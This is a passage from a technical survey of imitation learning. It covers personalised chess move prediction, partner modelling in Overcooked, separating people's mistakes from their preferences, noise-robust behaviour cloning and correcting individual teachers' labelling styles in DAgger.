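With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the shared one, probably because it memorised details of too small a sample. With enough data, the gain averaged 4 to 5 percentage points. This gain must come from something other than overall strength, which the nearest Maia model already accounts for.

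That gain is enough to identify people reliably. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by one player and picked the model that predicted the most moves. That model belonged to the right player 98% of the time. This works because a hundred games contain about 4,000 moves by one player, so a model that predicts 55% of them gets 200 more right than one that predicts 50%. Chance typically changes the number a model gets right by only about 32.

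Players' mistakes were at least as individual as their good moves. The models identified the right player 98.9% of the time using only the moves that cut that player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A simple classifier given only the size of each player's errors was right 1.4% of the time. Players of similar strength therefore make mistakes in different positions, and a model cloned from everyone at one rating misses part of that pattern.

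### How much a new person has to supply

Few people could provide 5,000 games. Playing that many takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to about 20 games by borrowing from other players. Their system, Maia4All, starts from Maia-2, a single model that takes the player's rating level as an input in the form of a vector, a short list of adjustable numbers. They extend it in three steps:

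1. They choose "prototype" players with long records, spread evenly across the rating levels, and train the model with one vector per prototype instead of one per level.
2. A second network learns to recognise which prototype made a given set of moves. For a new player, it finds the most similar prototypes, and a weighted average of their vectors becomes the newcomer's starting vector.
3. Training on the newcomer's own games then adjusts this vector and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

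Maia-2 predicted 51.5% of the new players' moves without any personal data. Adjusting its vector directly on 20 games raised this only to 51.9%, while Maia4All reached 53.2% with 20 games and only 53.7% with 500. Adjusting the whole model instead of just the vector gave worse results with 20 games and slightly better ones with 500.

Twenty games from a newcomer are enough only because the prototypes are built from many more games by other people. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that each prototype needs around 2,500 games. The 1.7-point gain is about a third of what McIlroy-Young and colleagues obtained from players with 40,000 games, though the two studies tested different people. A newcomer who resembles none of the prototypes would presumably gain less.

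All these figures measure how often the move a model rates most likely matches the move the player made. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticises this measure for ignoring the natural variability of human decisions. A model can score well on it without ever making a player's less common choices.

A harder test for a model of one person is whether it still works when that person faces someone new. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested this on eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna fitted each player's model only to games against players outside the group, then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. Replacing the rating vector with a personal vector brought the split of wins, draws and losses closer to that of the real games but did less for the choice of openings. Adjusting the scores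 of the five most likely moves improved the choice of openings more than the split of results.

With the second method, the eight models matched the real openings better under the correct assignment of names than under any of the other 40,319. This suggests that the models captured something specific to each person that held in pairings outside their training data, although neither method recovered both aspects well. It may be harder to transfer a personal model to a new partner in a shared kitchen, where a cook's next move often depends on what the partner has just done.

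### One hidden code for a whole game

Fine-tuning requires a record of who played which game. Without that record, a program can still infer a latent variable, or hidden code, from behaviour. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a latent variable to produce practice partners for the kitchen game, a method they call GAMMA.

During training, an encoder reads a stretch of recorded play, τ, and outputs a probability distribution q over a code z made of 16 numbers. A decoder then predicts each of the cook's actions from z and the play so far. Training minimises:

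L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, play so far) + β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is log loss, averaged over codes drawn from q, and the second is the usual penalty on the codes, weighted by β. To create a partner, the program draws z once from a standard normal distribution, N(0, I), and keeps it fixed for the whole game. This addresses the problem at the four junctions because a single code can set the direction at all of them.

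The version that did best with people, GAMMA HA, starts from 100,000 games between simulated cooks. It then uses a few dozen human games to adjust the decoder and centre the draws of z on the human players' average code. Centring on the average assumes that people's codes form a single cluster. If they formed two separate groups, the average could represent a cook who plays like neither group.

Eighty people played one-minute games with agents that had trained with different partners. The games took place in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a harder variant that adds tomatoes.

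| The agent's practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| A latent-variable model of human players | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| A varied population of simulated cooks | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| A latent-variable model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA HA (the same, adapted to human games) | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The first two rows are the most direct test of whether a hidden code improves on one pooled clone. The code helped in Counter Circuit (p = .01), but in Multi-strategy Counter the score was lower with it, though not significantly. A few dozen games are probably too few for the model to learn how people vary. GAMMA HA had the highest average in both layouts, but in Multi-strategy Counter its lead over the agent that practised with an ordinary clone could easily be chance (p = .43).

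A latent variable also cannot produce a kind of partner that is missing from the data. In another condition, Liang and colleagues used a simulated population that never cooked with tomatoes. The partners generated from it never used tomatoes either, and the resulting agent averaged only 34.7 points in Multi-strategy Counter.

Participants' play changed from one game to the next. About half described themselves as new to Overcooked, and scores rose as participants played more rounds. So a code inferred from someone's first game may be out of date by the eighth.

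### Adapting to a new partner during play

An agent that practises with many partners may settle on a compromise that works tolerably with everyone instead of adapting to each one. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. He learns the correct answer after each of 16 rounds. There are 24 ways to match the letters to the numbers, so a Bob who meets a new Alice has to work out her code as they play. When they trained a single Bob with a growing pool of Alices, he had increasing trouble adapting.

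Their alternative is a library of partner types. For the kitchen game, they train ten simulated cooks with different rewards and use the partner-swapping ratio to group those that cook well together. They train one specialist agent for each group. During a game, one network per group predicts what the partner intends to do next, such as taking an onion from the pile. A general network, trained on all the groups, also predicts this. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have stayed closest to the general network's.

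In six of seven layouts, this approach matched or outperformed a single agent trained with all ten cooks. It did so in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. The advantage grew with the number of training partners. However, the agent has to start with a randomly chosen specialist because it has not yet seen the partner act. It also always picks the nearest group, even if the partner resembles none of them. Ni and colleagues tested it only with simulated partners, which keep the same policy throughout, so we don't yet know how well it works with a person who is also adapting to the agent.

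Tisnikar and colleagues' agent uses no library and instead represents its partner as a list of things that person can or cannot do. After each task, it proposes many such lists, plans the task under each, and keeps those whose plans resemble what happened. What it learns in one task carries over to the next, whereas a walking direction learned in one kitchen may not apply in another. In 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, people often departed from the single plan computed for their abilities. Comparing their play with a range of plausible plans gave much better estimates of those abilities.

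An agent can also adapt from a few examples given as input. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) uses the same mixture formula for robots, replacing the person with the controller, the software that turns commands into motor forces. An operator whose robot arm yields on contact can press a USB plug against the port and feel for the opening. With a stiff arm, this would jam the plug, so the operator lines it up first. A policy trained on pooled demonstrations succeeded in 17.5% of attempts with types of controller absent from its training data. A policy that first received three demonstrations recorded with the new controller succeeded in 50.3%.

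In a related test, the policy received a description of the controller but no demonstrations of the task with it. It succeeded in 12% of attempts with the description alone, and in 50% when it also received examples of an expert using that controller for another task. A label is of little use unless the policy has learned what behaviour goes with it. The same should hold for a person's name, although people may change their approach between tasks more than a controller does.

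### Sorting games without names

Many demonstration datasets don't record who gave each demonstration. Whether a program can still separate the people depends first on how the data are divided. If the log consists of loose state-action pairs, Ana and Ben together look the same as one cook who tosses a coin at every junction. If the log is divided into games, Ana and Ben produce only two sequences of turns, while the coin-tosser produces all 16. But if each game had only one junction, no number of games would be enough to distinguish the pair from the coin-tosser.

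Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, study how well programs recover identities from unlabelled episodes. Their method assumes that each episode comes from one unchanging policy and looks for the code that best explains how its actions depend on the states. They then use the true names to check whether a simple classifier can read the identity from the code.

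On the hardest test with a simulated hopping robot, the classifier identified the policy every time, compared with 50 to 76% for three other methods. It was much less accurate on human data. For 21 Formula 1 drivers in unfamiliar racing conditions, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. On another split of the data, it did no better than chance. For chess players, it was right 50% of the time, while another method that summarised past moves reached 70%.

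A program can also separate episodes by the wrong features. Kang and Narasimhan warn that a code may reflect which states a person visited, or which actions they used most, instead of what they do in a given state. In the racing data, it was easier to identify the track from the codes than to identify the driver. A program that sorted kitchen games this way might group them by starting position instead of by how the cooks play.

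The success of clustering can be hard to judge even when players' names are available for checking. Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, sorted 140 games by 14 players of a modified Overcooked into three clusters without using the names. For 13 of the 14, at least half of their ten games fell into one cluster, but about nine players would have met that standard if each game had been assigned at random to one of three equal clusters. The clusters do reflect personal habits to some extent, since one player had nine games in a single cluster and another had eight. The only player who didn't meet the standard reported trying out different strategies.

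## Telling a person's mistakes from a person's preferences

Even a perfect clone of one named person does not show which of that person's habits they would want a machine to copy. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Cloning estimates which action follows which state, and nothing else.
2. Different pairs of goal and bias can lead to the same action in every state.
3. What a person wants copied, corrected or supported depends on their goal as well as their actions.

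Two people can therefore have identical clones and want different help, and nothing in the clone reveals which of them it came from.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare cloning with what economists call a reduced-form model, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. Such a summary doesn't require assuming that people act sensibly, but it is of little use under conditions the records don't cover. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its records contain little evidence of how people would behave under a low tax. To predict this, economists first had to estimate what car owners want, which required assuming that owners choose rationally given their beliefs.

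### Two cooks who fetch tomatoes

The tomato kitchen of Yu and colleagues illustrates the second and third premises. Onion soup and tomato soup each score 20 points there, but tomato soup takes more walking. Suppose a pair has time for ten onion soups or seven tomato soups. One cook values a tomato soup twice as much as an onion soup. The other wants the highest score but wrongly thinks tomato soup scores 30.

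| | Tomato lover | Mistaken cook |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tomato soup (worth 2, onion soup 1) | The highest score |
| Believed score for a tomato soup | 20 points | 30 points |
| Expected value of ten onion soups | 10 | 200 points |
| Expected value of seven tomato soups | 14 | 210 points |
| Action | Fetches tomatoes | Fetches tomatoes |
| Help wanted during the game | Someone to add tomatoes | Someone to point out the real scores |
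| What a machine should cook in their place | Tomato soup | Onion soup |

A clone of either cook fetches tomatoes, which earns the mistaken cook 140 points instead of 200. More demonstrations would only make the clone repeat the mistake more reliably.

If someone told the two cooks the real scores, the tomato lover would keep using tomatoes and the mistaken cook would switch to onions. But no one tells them in the recorded games, so a clone cannot learn the difference from those games.

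### Why a complete record is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a record of a person's behaviour in every possible situation would not distinguish their mistakes from their preferences without further assumptions.

A person can be modelled as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's reasoning and biases. An observer can see only the resulting policy, π = p(R). A theorem states that for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof is to take the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

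Three extreme explanations therefore fit any behaviour at all.

| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | The same way whatever the goal |
| Perfectly rational | To take exactly the actions they take | Always the most rewarding action |
| Perfectly irrational | To avoid exactly the actions they take | Always the least rewarding action |

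Choosing the simplest explanation would not single out one of the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, all three are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs little more than a program for the policy itself. A sensible account of a person must also specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a sensible account is longer than the extreme ones.

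"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that simplicity cannot separate a sensible account of a person's behaviour from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. Written as programs, the two accounts have nearly the same length. An assistant that chose the wrong one would work directly against the person.

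Further observation can sometimes distinguish a person's mistakes from their preferences. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would show which is right.

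That works because we assume Alice tries to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption, and they point out that people must share many of them because they often agree about one another's motives. Assuming that people pursue their goals rules out the indifferent and perfectly irrational explanations, but not the perfectly rational one, in which every slip is something the person wanted. To rule that out, an observer must also assume something about what people want, such as that cooks care about soup and not about particular hand movements.

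### When an observer sees only choices

An observer who knows what people choose, but not how their choices turn out, faces a further difficulty. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. The user learns from experience but sometimes misperceives the result. If the user sees a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, an option with success rate μ appears to have the rate:

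ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, an option that succeeds half the time appears to the biased user to succeed 60% of the time, so this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no number of observed choices can distinguish the two users. Their classifiers, given up to 800 choices per user, were right 50.0% of the time. An observer who also saw the outcomes could gradually tell the users apart, so a kitchen log that records the score does not have this particular problem.

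The researchers also had the observer intervene with simulated users, some of whom had a confirmation bias that made them overlook failures of an option they already believed in. When the observer made an option fail repeatedly, unbiased users soon abandoned it, while biased users kept choosing it. Telling the two groups apart reliably took 16 to 27 rounds. The test can fail for a user whose misperceptions don't depend on their beliefs.

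Biechy and colleagues say that forcing so many failures would be far too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Telling a cook the true scores is also an intervention, but it avoids both problems.

### Assumptions that allow progress

Most methods that infer goals from behaviour assume that people are Boltzmann rational, meaning that they choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, people make small mistakes often and large ones rarely, so their mistakes give information about their preferences. For example, if a cook fetches tomatoes 73% of the time and onions 27%, we can infer that tomatoes are worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, more to that cook.

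Without an assumption of this kind, an observer can learn much less from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well, and assumes only that their average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can learn which action the person prefers in each state, but not how strongly they prefer it or how they rank the other actions. If the person is Boltzmann rational, the observer can estimate the whole reward, with an error that depends on how often the person visited each state.

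Knowing a person's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so the observer can tell which one it is.

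An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that they enjoy long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues joke that an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

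They therefore tried to learn the bias from data, using a neural network as the planner. This required two assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. For the other, they tried two alternatives:

- **Some goals are known.** The network learns how the person plans from tasks in which the researchers know what the person wanted. It then infers the goals in other tasks.
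- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner. Training then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The test used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted or overconfident, and half of the 12 acted partly at random. Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for each inferred reward, then measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

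| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown bias, some goals known | 89.5% |
| Unknown bias, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown bias, no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a fixed type of demonstrator, but without the second assumption (last row), the program recovered almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. Yet this version predicted their moves best. When the researchers rearranged the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 62 to 64% for the two successful versions. Good predictions, which are all that cloning is designed to produce, are therefore not evidence that a program has found the person's goal.

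Shah and colleagues were not very optimistic about their method, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the network about 87%. But the exact planner did badly with some demonstrators who acted partly at random. It recovered only 8.7% of the reward when such a demonstrator was otherwise optimal, though it recovered 92.1% when the demonstrator was underconfident.

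Bias also did little harm to scores in these grid worlds, because a program could do well by identifying the best square, which even a biased demonstrator usually reached. The study included no human demonstrators, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Partners with hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues generate many simulated partners with different goals and train an agent to work with all of them. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), does not infer anyone's goal from data.

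Each invented partner has a hidden reward for particular events. For example, it might gain 10 points for putting a tomato in a pot and lose 5 for picking up an onion. The partner learns to maximise this hidden reward while playing alongside a second program that maximises the real score. Yu and colleagues trained 36 such partners with randomly chosen rewards and kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most. They added 18 partners trained on the real score, taken from three stages of each of six training runs. The final agent practised with both groups of 18. It tried to maximise the real score and could use its memory of the game so far to work out what kind of partner it had.

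The method builds on the lemma that any fixed policy is optimal under some hidden reward. The proof assumes that the partner also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. One reward that works is the logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to each action. If a cook goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, the rewards are ln 0.7 = −0.36 for left and ln 0.3 = −1.20 for right. Always going left would earn more of this reward but lose the bonus, and a 70/30 split gives the highest total.

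This reward only restates the cook's behaviour, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly rational explanation. The lemma does not cover people who adapt to their partner, and little follows from it about the 18 invented partners, whose rewards depend on a short list of events the researchers chose.

HSP's training partners were varied enough to make a large difference. Yu and colleagues wrote simple programs with strong habits and paired them with HSP and with three other agents, which had also trained with varied partners, but only ones that pursued the real score. With a program that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP averaged 277.9 points and the others between 15.6 and 23.3. The difference was smaller when the program spent half its time delivering soup (234.6 against at most 180.4). With some of the other programs, HSP was no better than the best alternative. None of these programs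 was in HSP's training pool, but their habits involved the same kinds of events as the hidden rewards, which probably favoured HSP.

Sixty people then took part, 12 in each of five kitchens. They played freely with all four agents and ranked them by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible. People preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked another agent higher. In the tomato kitchen, HSP added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average; the other agents never did this. HSP still spoiled a tomato soup with an onion 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. When people chose to cook onions, HSP scored about as well as the rest.

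HSP also scored highest with people in Counter Circuit, by about one soup per game. But in the later comparison by Biswas and colleagues, it ranked third of four agents with people in that kitchen, so this advantage may depend on the players or on how researchers train the agents.

### What cloned players leave out

Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with the clones that Carroll and colleagues had trained on human games. HSP was clearly ahead in only one of three kitchens. Yu and colleagues suspected that the clones were too uniform to reveal the differences, so they compared the clones' games with the human games. They calculated the share of onions each player had put in the pots and the share of soups each player had served. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range in human games.

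Fitting one clone to many people may be part of the reason. If some people serve every soup and others leave all the serving to their partner, a clone that in effect switches between the two behaviours at every step will serve some of the soups in every game. A test with such clones includes few partners with strong habits, whether preferences or mistakes.

### Joining in without a diagnosis

An agent trained with HSP adds tomatoes without finding out why its partner fetches them. If an assistant only has to fit in with someone's habits, experience with a wide range of behaviour can make it unnecessary to work out whether those habits are mistakes or preferences.

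HSP's final agent still tries to raise the game's score, and it helps the tomato lover only because tomato soup earns points. Suppose a partner enjoys laying out dishes along the counters. An agent that kept picking up the dishes to serve soup would raise the score but spoil what the partner was doing. To support a wish that the score doesn't reward, an agent needs some idea of what the wish is.

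Fitting in with the mistaken cook is also not the best way to help, because that cook ends up with 140 points instead of 200. An assistant could tell both cooks the real scores without knowing which one is mistaken. If the explanation takes time worth 5 points and would gain a mistaken cook 60, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 12. The cook who prefers tomatoes loses a few seconds and carries on. This approach assumes that the assistant can talk to the cook and has some idea of what the cook might have misunderstood.

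A machine that replaces the person has to make this distinction, because it then has nobody to follow or inform. The distinction also matters when conditions change. If tomato soup starts to score only 5 points, the mistaken cook may switch to onions when they hear about it, while the cook who loves tomatoes may not. An assistant that knows only their past behaviour has no basis for predicting which cook will switch.

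### Treating variation as noise

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, try to remove mistakes from the demonstrations. They assume that every demonstrator is trying to show the same policy, and that each recorded action is the intended one plus an error. Their method, Counter-BC, looks for a simple policy that stays close to the recorded actions.

For each recorded action, the method considers the set C of all actions within a distance Δ of it. Its loss for that action is equivalent to:

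−log π(C | s) + H(π within C)

The first term is small when the clone is likely to choose an action inside the set. The second term, the entropy H, measures how widely the clone spreads its choices within the set, and is small when the clone concentrates on one action. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary cloning.

Suppose three drivers steer 8, 11 and 14 degrees to the right in nearly the same situation, and Δ is 4 degrees. The three sets run from 4 to 12, 7 to 15 and 10 to 18, so any angle from 10 to 12 lies in all of them. The clone can learn one of these angles and treat the differences between the drivers as errors. Because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, this angle will usually be close to the ones the clone outputs in neighbouring states.

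How well the method recovers the intended policy depends on Δ. In one example, the intended policy was a V-shaped curve, and the recorded actions were scattered around it. Ordinary cloning produced an uneven curve that followed some of the scatter. A moderate Δ recovered the V more cleanly, but a very large one flattened it. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when the actions are scaled to a maximum size of 1, with larger values for less skilled teachers.

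The tests of Counter-BC used new demonstrations from 20 people on three simulated tasks, along with the can-moving demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues had recorded from six operators. Counter-BC improved on ordinary cloning by 10% at a road junction, 39% at balancing a pole and 21% at moving the can. The improvement on a car-racing task was 2,370%, but the percentage is probably so large because the ordinary clones made hardly any progress.

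The same 20 people then used a joystick to show a real robot arm how to hit an air hockey puck. Their demonstrations included missed and off-centre shots. Sagheb and Losey trained each type of clone 50 times, on between 10 and 160 seconds of play. Counter-BC clones hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary clones and two other kinds designed for imperfect demonstrations, and took less time per hit.

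In tests with simulated demonstrators, Counter-BC's advantage grew with the amount of noise in the demonstrations and disappeared when they were perfect. When the demonstrator usually acted perfectly but occasionally made a random move, a method that favours the most common action sometimes did better than Counter-BC.

Like the pruning that smoothed the early flight clones, Counter-BC can remove occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If a driver always steers 10 degrees too far, nothing in the loss moves the clone towards the right angle.

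### A player who varies on purpose

The people in the air hockey study were all trying to do the same thing, so it was reasonable to treat their differences as errors. But a person playing against an opponent might deliberately send half of their shots 15 degrees to the left and half 15 degrees to the right, so that the opponent cannot predict them. With Δ set to 20 degrees, the set around the left-hand shots runs from 35 degrees left to 5 degrees right, and the set around the right-hand shots is its mirror image. The two sets overlap between 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right. Counter-BC can therefore minimize its loss by hitting every shot straight ahead, even though this player never did so and a straight shot is the easiest to block.

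A clumsy player who always aims straight but misses by 15 degrees to either side could leave the same record. Counter-BC would then recover what this player meant to do. The method gives the same answer for both players, but the answer is correct only for the player who fits its assumption about errors.

Choices that are further apart cause a different problem. If drivers pass an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right, the two sets no longer overlap when Δ is 20 degrees. The outcome should then depend on the type of policy, although Sagheb and Losey expect the clone to settle on one side. The loss heavily penalises a clone that never goes near the other side. A policy with two peaks could keep both routes, but the policies in their experiments were bell curves with a single peak, which might end up between the two routes and steer at the obstacle, as a clone trained with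 squared loss does.

Sagheb and Losey suggest sorting demonstrations by intent before training when the demonstrators have different goals. The two hockey players' records give no basis for sorting, but watching each player practise alone might provide one. The clumsy player would still miss to either side, while the other would have no reason to vary their shots without an opponent to deceive.

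## Teachers who correct in different ways

Corrections, like demonstrations, reflect the habits of the person giving them. DAgger depends on corrections, but people who do a task well can still be poor at correcting a learner, and their mistakes vary from person to person.

### Why labelling is harder than doing

A driver who turns the wheel too little sees the car drift and turns it a bit more. No single action has to be exactly right, because the driver sees the effect of each one and can adjust. A teacher who only labels states does not get this feedback and has to guess how the car would have responded.

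Live labels also tend to come late, because the car keeps moving while the teacher notices what it is doing, decides what it should do instead and turns the wheel. Slowing down a recording gives the teacher more time but makes the work longer. A one-minute drive recorded ten times a second contains 600 states, and DAgger needs new labels in every round. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes this as too much work for a human expert, at least in robotics. Schrum and colleagues add that the workload can tire teachers and so lead to poor results.

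*Physical AI* describes two ways to reduce the teacher's work. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help only in states that are unfamiliar or look risky. In HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), the teacher watches and takes over when the robot is struggling.

### Ten teachers and a pile of objects

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested whether DAgger still beats cloning when the expert is a person. Ten students taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate and extend, and its neural network received images from a camera above the table.

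Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, which both methods used as starting data. For cloning, the student then gave 40 more. For DAgger, the robot made 40 attempts in two rounds of 20. The student watched them on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark how the arm should have moved, with an overlay showing the size of each movement. This took each student about two hours.

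Laskey and colleagues tested every policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. The clones succeeded about 60% of the time and the DAgger policies about 40%.

One possible reason is that DAgger collects harder states. Demonstrators mostly pushed forwards and sideways, while the half-trained robot got into places where it had to back out or turn sharply. A simulation shows that harder states can hurt learning even when every label is correct. In it, an object had to reach a target and became four times as heavy in one region of the map. The expert never entered that region, so a clone with a linear policy learned to match the expert. The DAgger learner entered it, and no single linear policy could fit the right actions for both weights.

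The students' labels were also unreliable. Laskey and colleagues asked five of them to steer the arm through five demonstrations each, and then to label the same demonstrations with the mouse, trying to match their original movements. The correlation between the labels and the original movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. If people cannot reproduce their own movements this way, they will probably find it even harder to correct a robot doing something they would never do.

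In simulated grid worlds with a program as the expert, DAgger was clearly better only when the learner was a simple linear classifier. With a more flexible learner, the two methods did equally well. They still did when the researchers replaced some labels with random ones, although both needed more data. The random mistakes averaged out, which a teacher's consistent habits would not do.

### Too far or not far enough, early or late

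Schrum and colleagues measure whether a teacher corrects too much or too little, and too early or too late. They compare the teacher's labels with the best labels, which a planning program computes. Dynamic time warping stretches and squeezes the two series in time until their shapes line up as well as possible.

The researchers then add up the differences in size between the matched labels. A difference is positive if the person turned the wheel further than the best label indicates and negative if they turned it less. To measure timing, the researchers check which way the matches are shifted. If most of the person's labels match best labels from later in the drive, the person is early.

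A badly timed label may point the wrong way, whereas one that is only too large still points the right way. On a road that bends left and then right, a teacher who is always two steps late will still be steering left when the right bend begins, and one who is always two steps early will steer right before the left bend ends.

| Step | Road | Best label | Late teacher | Early teacher | Average of the two teachers |
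|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Straight | 0° | 0° | 20° left | 10° left |
| 3–4 | Left bend | 20° left | 0° | 20° right | 10° right |
| 5–6 | Right bend | 20° right | 20° left | 0° | 10° left |
| 7–8 | Straight | 0° | 20° right | 0° | 10° right |

The teacher who corrects late gives the right actions in the right order but pairs each one with the wrong state. A learner that copies these labels drives straight on at the left bend and steers left at the right bend. More drives with the same teacher reinforce the error.

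Combining the two teachers does not help either, because a policy trained with squared loss learns their average, which points the wrong way at both bends. Averaging can cancel errors in the size of a correction, since labels of 10 and 30 degrees average to 20, but it generally doesn't cancel errors in timing.

If a teacher's labels are always two steps late, moving each label back two steps corrects the delay. This requires knowing who gave the labels and how late that person tends to be.

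### Learning a teacher's style from practice drives

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, built a system that estimates each teacher's style and adjusts their labels before DAgger uses them. It works as follows:

1. Everyone watches the same recorded drives of a simulated car, some successful and some not, and turns a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. For each point in these calibration drives, a planning program finds the best route to the goal, and a controller works out the best wheel angle. The researchers therefore know how far off each label is.
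2. Each person gets an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents their style. A neural network reads the embedding and a stretch of the person's labels, and predicts the difference between the person's label and the best one.
3. Training adjusts the network and the embeddings together. When a new teacher arrives, the network stays fixed. The new teacher's embedding starts at the average of the earlier ones, and their own calibration drives are used only to adjust it.
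4. The new teacher then corrects a learner on a different task. The system adds the predicted difference to each label and passes the result to DAgger.

The labels in step 2 run from shortly before the moment in question to shortly after it. The later labels matter because a late teacher responds to a state after it has occurred. In the table, the late teacher's response to the left bend appears at steps 5 and 6.

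Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L = ‖ŵ − w‖ + λ‖d − d̂‖

Here d is the true difference between the best label and the person's label, and d̂ is the network's prediction of d. The embedding is w, and ŵ is an estimate of w that another part of the network makes from the person's labels and d̂. Including the error in ŵ encourages the embedding to carry information about how the person labels. The weight λ sets the balance between the errors in d̂ and ŵ.

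The network that adjusts the labels does not take the camera image or the car's position as input, so it can learn to shift or rescale a person's labels but cannot add a correction the person missed. If a teacher doesn't notice an obstacle and so never steers around it, the adjusted labels will probably lead the car into it too.

### Forty-two teachers with three learners each

Seventy-six people did the calibration drives to train the network. Another 42 did the drives and then taught three learners to steer a simulated car to a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. All three started from the same demonstration. One was a clone that got further demonstrations, one used DAgger with the person's own labels, and one used DAgger with labels adjusted by MIND MELD. Each person taught them in a random order.

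On the calibration drives, the adjustment improved the labels of these 42 people by 37.6%, compared with 55% for the 76 people whose labels had trained the network. The learners with adjusted labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those using ordinary DAgger and 2.6 times as often as the clones. By the seventh round, every learner with adjusted labels had reached the ball at least once, which never happened in either of the other two groups.

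Teachers also rated the work as less demanding with MIND MELD than with ordinary DAgger, although they did the same thing in both cases. Correcting a car may be less tiring when its driving is improving.

Ordinary DAgger did somewhat better than cloning in this study, ending an average of 24.8 units from the ball, compared with 28.2 for cloning. Laskey and colleagues had found the opposite. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but correcting was much more like doing the task in this study, where teachers turned a steering wheel to correct driving, than in Laskey's, where they marked a video with a mouse to correct a robot arm.

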